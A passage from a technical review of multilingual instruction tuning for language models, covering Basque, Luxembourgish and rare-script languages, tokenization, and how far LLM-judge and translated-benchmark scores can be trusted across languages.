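Even for the tuning language, the evidence that pretraining share doesn't matter is thin. The correlation leaves out English, so it probably rests on 11 languages, too few to rule out a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. All of them were also among the 50 most frequent languages in PaLM 2's data. The Slavic comparison covers only related languages, so it doesn't show whether tuning on Polish would improve Czech more than tuning on Japanese.

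### Three causes of a gap

A model can do badly in a language because it can't write the language, lacks the relevant knowledge, or has never seen the format users expect. A few examples can be expected to fix only the last of these problems.

Llama 2 could not write Greek, Hindi or Icelandic. After multilingual tuning, its replies in these languages passed an automatic language check and looked convincing at first, but Kew and colleagues read some of the replies and found them "mostly nonsensical". The model had learned to answer a Hindi prompt in Hindi, but not to write Hindi that made sense.

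Llama 3.1 70B is an example of missing knowledge. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) gave it two sets of quiz questions in Basque. It correctly answered 84% of the questions about the world in general, but only 54% of those about the Basque Country. It could evidently read Basque well enough to take the quiz, so it mostly lacked the facts. Sometimes a model has the facts but can't use them in another language, as with Llama 2 and the rules of American sports.

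The clearest case of a missing format is Llama 2's tendency to answer German questions in English, which a few hundred conversations in other languages largely corrected. The jump in Llama 3.1 8B's maths scores after 100 examples per language is probably another case.

Enevoldsen and colleagues told the models to put the final number in a box and counted any unboxed answer as wrong. The models boxed 94.5% of their German answers but only 77.1% of their Marathi ones, so some of the Marathi gap might be a matter of format, which a few examples could fix. But a model may also leave out the box because it misread the instruction, or because its answer broke down before the end. The researchers also checked how many of the numbers in the correct solution appeared in each response. Models with less web text in a language did somewhat worse at picking up the numbers in the problem, worse still at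 the intermediate results, and worst at the final answer. Their difficulties therefore build up over the solution, which a missing box can't explain.

A developer often doesn't need to train a model to find out why a language lags. A native speaker can judge from a few dozen replies whether the model can write the language. If the model answers a question correctly in English but not in that language, it has the knowledge. If a few examples in the prompt solve the problem, a small amount of tuning data probably will too.

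### Eighteen ways to make a Basque assistant

Sainz and colleagues used Basque to test directly whether a language needs more ordinary text or more instructions. Basque is a useful case because it has no known relatives, about a thousandth as much text in Common Crawl as English, and no large instruction dataset.

They used three starting models with eight billion parameters: the base version of Llama 3.1, a version of that base model with further pretraining on Basque, and Meta's instruction-tuned version. They then trained each of these on different combinations of three kinds of data:

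- 4.3 million Basque documents, such as news and Wikipedia articles, with about 3.5 billion tokens in all
- about a million English instructions and answers, which they had Llama 3.1 itself write
- Basque translations of such instructions, which they made with the Basque base model

Three starting models and eight possible combinations of data (including none) give 24 versions. Excluding those that would have repeated a model's earlier training left 18.

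They tested the models on questions with known answers and also asked Basque speakers to compare the models' responses. Over two weeks, about 1,680 people wrote their own prompts and chose between two anonymous responses, judging content and language separately. A statistical method turned their 12,890 judgments into a score for each model, similar to a chess rating. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 300-point lead wins about 85%.

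The table shows the results for the best versions, which all started from the instruction-tuned Llama. It also includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced, for comparison.

| Model and added training | Average accuracy in Basque | Accuracy on Basque culture | Rating for language | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 50.8 | 45.0 | 783 | 722 |
| 8B, Basque text and English instructions | 62.3 | 65.2 | 1036 | 1038 |
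| 8B, Basque text and Basque instructions | 61.5 | 66.1 | 1034 | 1050 |
| 8B, Basque text and both sets of instructions | 62.4 | 65.6 | 1038 | 1050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 68.1 | 53.5 | not rated | not rated |
| 70B, Basque text and English instructions | 77.5 | 77.7 | 1083 | 1141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.5 | 80.5 | 1082 | 1153 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 74.8 | 1093 | 1188 |

Training on Basque text made by far the largest difference. When the training data included no Basque instructions, adding the text raised accuracy by up to 12 points and the overall rating by more than 300. It improved both the models' Basque and their knowledge. The 8B model trained on the text did better on Basque culture than the 70B model that wasn't, so greater size did not make up for the missing text.

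The language of the instructions hardly mattered when the training mixture included Basque text. English instructions led to the same rating for language quality as Basque ones and nearly the same overall rating. The 70B model was trained without Basque instructions, yet people rated its Basque as highly as that of the two commercial models.

Instructions in some language were still necessary. When Sainz and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama on Basque text alone, it lost some of its ability to act as an assistant. Adding instructions in either English or Basque raised its rating by nearly 100 points but barely changed its accuracy on the fixed tests. This is what we would expect if instructions mainly teach the format of a response.

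They describe Basque text as essential, which slightly overstates what their experiment shows. The text helped less when the training data included Basque instructions, so the instructions could replace some of it. But a million translated instructions also contain a great deal of Basque, and the model that translated them had itself learned from the Basque text. They did not test a few hundred or a few thousand Basque instructions without such text. Given how much the full set added, a few hundred seems very unlikely to have been enough.

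Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama worked better than starting from either base model. As this model improved in Basque, it got somewhat worse in English and Spanish, and it declined least when trained on Basque text and English instructions. Developers working on other languages may not be able to copy the method, because it used 3.5 billion tokens of Basque. That is about as much text as Llama 2 had in German, and many languages have far less. The experiment also covers only one language and one family of models.

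### When fine-tuning teaches almost nothing

For some languages, even training on examples in the language barely helps. In *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) tested small versions of DeepSeek, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 on 20 poorly supported languages. The models had to sort texts into seven topics, and always choosing the most common topic would give 25% accuracy. The researchers then tuned each model on labelled texts in one language at a time.

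Average accuracy rose above 60% after tuning in the 15 languages written in Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic script. The other five use rare scripts, and their results varied. With DeepSeek, accuracy rose above 45% in Dzongkha (spoken in Bhutan) and Tigrinya (Eritrea and Ethiopia). It improved only a little in N'Ko and Tamasheq, both from West Africa, and stayed just below 25% in Santali, from India. In the languages that improved least, the model began to overfit very early, memorizing the training texts instead of learning anything general.

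Li and colleagues link these failures to two measures. The token-to-byte ratio shows how well the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, handles a language:

$$\mathrm{TBR} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

A byte is the smallest unit in which computers store text. The English word "water" takes five bytes and is usually a single token, or 0.2 tokens per byte. DeepSeek produced 0.99 tokens per byte for Santali, so it split nearly all the text into single bytes. Each Santali letter takes three bytes, so a six-letter word becomes about 18 tokens, none of which means anything on its own.

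Information parity measures how well the model predicts text in the language, compared with the same text in English:

$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{-\log p(\text{English text})}{-\log p(\text{its translation})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the text. If a Tigrinya translation is four times as hard for the model to predict as the English original, the parity is 0.25. A low value suggests that the pretraining data contained little of the language. The paper's wording inverts the fraction, but only this form fits its statement that low scores mean weak coverage.

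Tuning tended to fail where the token-to-byte ratio was high and information parity was low. Each factor seems to matter separately. DeepSeek split Tigrinya into bytes almost as completely as Santali and N'Ko, but it predicted Tigrinya better and gained more from tuning. Llama 3.2 predicted Dzongkha and Tigrinya about equally well, but its tokenizer used fewer tokens per byte for Dzongkha, and tuning helped Dzongkha more. These comparisons cover only a few languages, so other differences may have contributed.

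Tokenization probably matters less for better-supported languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared how efficiently different models tokenize text in the same language and found no clear effect on maths accuracy. But none of their 15 languages has a script as rare as Santali's.

In the languages where models were least accurate to begin with, adding one translated sentence to the prompt sometimes helped more than tuning the model. Li and colleagues added a sentence in the target language that resembled the text to be classified, along with its English translation but not its topic. In languages with a starting accuracy below 30%, this raised accuracy by more than 22 points on average, and by 36 points for Santali with Llama 3.2. The models could already sort texts by topic, so the obstacle was the language itself. Li and colleagues recommend against tuning a model on languages in scripts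 it has never seen. That advice is well supported for small models and topic labels, but they did not test whether the models could write in these languages.

### Luxembourgish, a near best case

Luxembourgish has only about 400,000 speakers but many advantages for transfer. It is close to German, borrows heavily from French and uses the Latin alphabet. It also has its own Wikipedia and an unusually large amount of online text for a language of its size. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, regard it as close to a best case for a low-resource language. Yet they report that even large closed models are noticeably less fluent in it than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German. They conclude that transfer from larger languages is necessary but not sufficient.

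The paper brings together earlier studies without reporting new model scores, and it acknowledges that the idea of a best case is partly an assumption. But the idea fits the Basque results and explains why adding whatever data is available may not help. The paper also checks four public collections of English sentences paired with Luxembourgish translations to see how much of the supposed Luxembourgish was in another language.

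| Collection | Share not in Luxembourgish |
|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 0.8% |
| NLLB | 21.4% |
| KDE4 | 70.1% |
| CCMatrix | 99.4% |

Training on CCMatrix would add almost no Luxembourgish. To get reliable sentence pairs, the researchers instead matched articles that a Luxembourg news publisher had released in several languages within three days of each other, then matched the sentences within them.

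One automatic method generated Luxembourgish instruction data by having a language model write instructions for Luxembourgish texts, but the model's Luxembourgish was too weak and many instructions were clumsy or imprecise. Philippy and colleagues kept the Luxembourgish texts as answers but had the instructions written in English, French and German. Models did better with these pairs as examples in their prompts than with examples entirely in Luxembourgish. A developer with a limited budget for a language like this should therefore spend it on answers written by native speakers, and can leave the instructions in a language the model handles well.

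## How far the scores can be trusted

The scores in these studies are good enough to show which of two tuning mixtures works better in a well-supported language. They are weaker evidence that a speaker of the language would find the responses good, especially in low-resource languages, where researchers often don't ask speakers to judge them. Most of the early results rely on LLM judges and machine-translated prompts, and both introduce errors.

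### How often judges agree with people

Shaham and colleagues tested their PaLM 2 judge in four languages. In each, two native speakers compared pairs of responses to 50 instructions, and the researchers measured how often the judge made the same choice. A tie called by only one side counted as half an agreement.

| Agreement between | English | Spanish | Russian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and human | 79.5% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
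| Two humans | 85.0% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |

The judge did well, coming within 2.5 to 7 points of the agreement between two people. But under this rule a judge that picked at random would score 50%, so 75% is only halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. With 50 instructions per language, the differences between languages could be due to chance. The researchers did not check the judge in Swahili, Hindi or Estonian.

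Random errors by a judge pull every score towards 50. Suppose a judge picks the better response 77% of the time and there are no ties. A model that deserves a score of 40 will then get

$$0.77 \times 40 + 0.23 \times 60 = 44.6.$$

Errors of this kind would make the rise in scores with 40 non-English examples look smaller, so they can't explain it. But they do weaken claims of parity. The models tuned on four languages averaged nearly 50 in held-out languages, and a more accurate judge might have scored them lower.

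Weber and colleagues found lower agreement in German. People and GPT-4 could prefer either response, call a tie or reject both. GPT-4 agreed with people on 39% of first responses, while people agreed with each other on 56%. The extra option makes agreement harder, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for PaLM 2. The order of the responses also affected GPT-4's verdict in 30% of cases for science and technology questions, but only 6% for maths.

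Even so, GPT-4 and the human raters both preferred the model tuned on five languages to the one tuned only on German. A judge can be wrong about many individual responses and still pick the better model overall, as long as its errors don't favour either model.

### Generous grades outside English

Some scoring errors favour one side of a comparison. The clearest case is the Llama 2 model that Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned on LIMA. GPT-3.5 gave it 1.52 out of 2 for helpfulness outside English, while human raters gave it 0.94. In Russian the scores were 1.40 and 0.68. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the difference to length, since this model wrote much longer responses than the others and GPT-3.5 is known to favour long answers.

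Length is probably not the main cause, because GPT-3.5 scored all seven models generously outside English. The table shows helpfulness scores for four of them.

| Base model and tuning data | English, humans | English, GPT-3.5 | Other languages, humans | Other languages, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly | 1.77 | 1.88 | 1.35 | 1.72 |
| Llama 2 13B, LIMA | 1.60 | 1.81 | 0.94 | 1.52 |
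| Llama 2 13B, translated Dolly | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 1.57 |
| TowerBase 7B, English Dolly | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.24 | 1.71 |

Averaged over all seven models, GPT-3.5 scored helpfulness 0.11 points higher than people did in English and 0.44 points higher in the other languages. The non-English gap for the LIMA model was 0.58, only 0.16 more than the average for the other six. Answer length may explain that extra 0.16, but not the rest of the gap. The gap was smaller in English partly because English scores were already close to the maximum of 2. People also scored answers to only 30 prompts, while GPT-3.5 scored answers to 113.

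GPT-3.5's generous scoring hides much of the gap between languages. For the main model, the gap between English and the other languages was 0.42 points in human ratings but 0.16 in GPT-3.5's. People and GPT-3.5 agreed more closely on the ranking of the models: they put the same three on top outside English, in the same order, and the LIMA model at or near the bottom. Both sets of ratings therefore support the finding that 1,000 English examples transfer badly, but GPT-3.5's scores understate how badly.

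Kew and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, and their grading instructions add a further problem. The top grade of 6 requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grades mentions factual accuracy or grammar, so a neatly formatted answer with wrong facts could score well. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a few examples teach format, so this scale is likely to show large gains from them even if the content doesn't improve.

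To find out whether the judge was more lenient in other languages, Kew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate the responses into English and then grade them again. The average grades barely changed, though the judge gave slightly higher grades to the original text in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese, Russian and Korean. This is only modest reassurance, because GPT-3.5 may have corrected clumsy or garbled sentences as it translated, and a judge that overlooks factual errors will probably overlook them in English too.

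The main result depends little on the judge's preferences, because much of the gain came from models replying in the right language, which a separate program checked.

### Judges in low-resource languages

The LLM judge gave low grades to Llama 2's Hindi, Greek and Icelandic replies, which passed the language check but were mostly nonsense. Judges tend to be too generous in such languages, so the finding that these languages barely improved is probably reliable, but a high grade in one of them would be harder to trust.

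Few researchers test for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight report no check of the judge, and three of these cover low-resource languages. The survey also cites a study by Rishav Hada and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

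A judge can also change its verdict when only the language changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same correct answers in several languages, 25 in all. An ideal judge would accept every answer. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

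$P$ is the share of verdict pairs that match, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average was about 0.3, and consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor a model trained specifically for multilingual use was reliably more consistent.

A kappa of 0.3 sounds worse than it is here, because nearly all the verdicts should be the same, which makes chance agreement high. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 85% of the correct maths answers, so $P_e = 0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.75$. Its kappa was 0.24, so $P$ was about 0.80. This means that for two languages picked at random, GPT-4o gave the same verdict on the same answer about four times out of five. Disagreeing with itself the remaining fifth of the time is still a high error rate for a judge that has to detect small differences between models.

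Newer judges have the same weakness. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested how well Qwen3 235B could judge whether summaries were faithful to news articles. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 77.9% in Spanish, 73.0% in Swahili, 68.0% in Hindi and 54.7% in Amharic. Guessing would give 50%. They then had the model answer a series of narrower questions about each summary, and trained a small program on English examples to combine the answers. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 70.1% to 74.9%. Accuracy in Amharic rose to 64.7%, but accuracy in Burmese fell slightly. Checking a summary against an article is more clearly defined than judging whether advice is helpful, so these figures may not carry over to chat.

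### What a relative score hides

Another limit of the PaLM 2 scores, which even a perfect judge could not remove, is that the opponent changes with the language. A model could score 50 in both English and Swahili even if native speakers would accept 90% of its responses in English but only half of them in Swahili.

Shaham and colleagues asked native speakers to rate the single-language models' responses in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew as excellent, pass or fail. The ratings were similar to or better than those Zhou and colleagues had reported for LIMA in English. A score of 50, which means parity with the single-language model, is therefore some evidence of good performance in these four languages. Nobody did the same for Swahili or Hindi, so a score of 50 there doesn't show that a model performs well.

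Comparisons within one language avoid this problem because the opponent stays the same. If a model scores higher in Swahili with 40 non-English examples than without them, it has improved relative to that opponent, however weak the opponent is.

### What translated prompts leave out

Translated test questions cover what English speakers wanted to know, in wording that native speakers of the target language might not use. Kew and colleagues inspected a sample of their GPT-3.5 translations and found most of them decent. But the Hindi translation of "bullet points" was literal, and a native speaker would more likely have written something like "important points". In languages such as German and French, the prompts mostly used formal and masculine forms. A model could do well on these prompts and still respond badly to casual messages or questions about local schools and taxes.

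Careful correction removes some of these faults. Weber and colleagues corrected DeepL's translations of their 80 test conversations by hand, making 31 edits to the German and 72 to the Italian, where DeepL had put the pronouns for the user in the plural. *XIFBench* checked its Google translations with GPT-4o and by translating them back into English, and found that only 0.29% of the requirements had changed in meaning. A translation that keeps its meaning can still sound foreign, however.

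Translated tuning data may also have an unfair advantage on a translated test. Kew and colleagues found no significant difference between tuning on conversations written by volunteers and tuning on GPT-3.5 translations of English ones. But GPT-3.5 had also translated the test prompts, so the models tuned on translations had been tuned on similar wording. The original conversations may have taught the models more natural German or more about German life, but this test would probably have missed it. The result supports using translations to get a model to reply in the right language, but not the broader claim that they are as good as native text.

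For PaLM 2, the same bias probably put the small mixture at a disadvantage. Google Translate produced both the tuning examples and the test prompts, but the mixture contained only 40 translated examples, while the comparison model in each non-English language was tuned on 4,640. Scores also rose in held-out languages, where the model had seen no translated examples. The benefit of the 40 examples is therefore unlikely to be an effect of translation.

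The Basque experiment by Sainz and colleagues largely avoided this problem, because Basque speakers wrote their own prompts and judged the responses. But it tested large instruction sets, and no comparable study has tested a few dozen examples.

### Instructions that a program can check

Tests such as IFEval need no judge, because a program can count paragraphs or look for a keyword. But they are hard to translate. Hindi script has no capital letters, so a request to answer in capitals makes no sense. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *IndicIFEval* that word order can also make it unnatural or impossible to start a response with a given word. They cite an earlier benchmark, Marco-Bench-MIF, which found that machine-translated tests understate accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with properly adapted ones. Translation errors can therefore make a model look worse outside English, which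 is the opposite of the effect generous judges have.

Newer benchmarks adapt the instructions to each language. *M-IFEval* (2025) adds requirements specific to French, Japanese and Spanish, such as avoiding the Japanese script katakana. Jayakumar and colleagues adapted IFEval to 14 South Asian languages and had native speakers check the prompts. The table covers the 321 prompts shared by all the languages and shows the percentage on which each model met every requirement. Newer versions have replaced the two closed models.

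| Model | English | Hindi | Average of 14 languages | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 (Odia) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 80.4 (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 64.8 (Sanskrit) |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 78.5 | 72.8 | 64.8 (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 38.2 | 28.0 (Odia) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 70.4 | 53.6 | 24.4 | 17.4 (Gujarati) |

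These results don't depend on an LLM judge, and they confirm that scores are lower in languages with less text, especially for small models. They can't show how many non-English examples a model needs, because the developers used different base models and tuning data.

The most direct program-checked evidence comes from Poro. When Zosa and colleagues added about 400 Finnish examples, Poro's accuracy on Finnish instructions hardly rose, and even with all 4,399 it gained only three points. Many of the checks ignore the language of the response, so an English reply with the right number of paragraphs passes. The small gains therefore may not contradict the early studies, although they seem to at first.

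A Finnish user would usually count that reply as a failure. If Poro met the requirements equally often in both languages, multiplying accuracy by reply-language agreement gives an estimate of the share of requirements that it met while replying in Finnish.

| Finnish examples | Accuracy | Replies in Finnish | Estimated accuracy in Finnish replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.4% | 47.5% | 15% |
| About 400 | 32.7% | 90.0% | 29% |
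| 4,399 | 34.5% | 95.7% | 33% |

By this estimate, the first 400 examples doubled the useful result, and the next 4,000 added about four points. The assumption is rough, since some requirements call for Finnish keywords that an English reply is less likely to contain. But the pattern matches the early findings that a small amount of data produces a large gain, mostly by changing the reply language, and that more data adds little.

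A program still can't determine whether a response is good. Jayakumar and colleagues found that models were good at avoiding forbidden words but much worse at including required ones. A model can avoid a word without knowing the language well, and a nonsensical reply in Hindi can meet that requirement as well as a helpful one.
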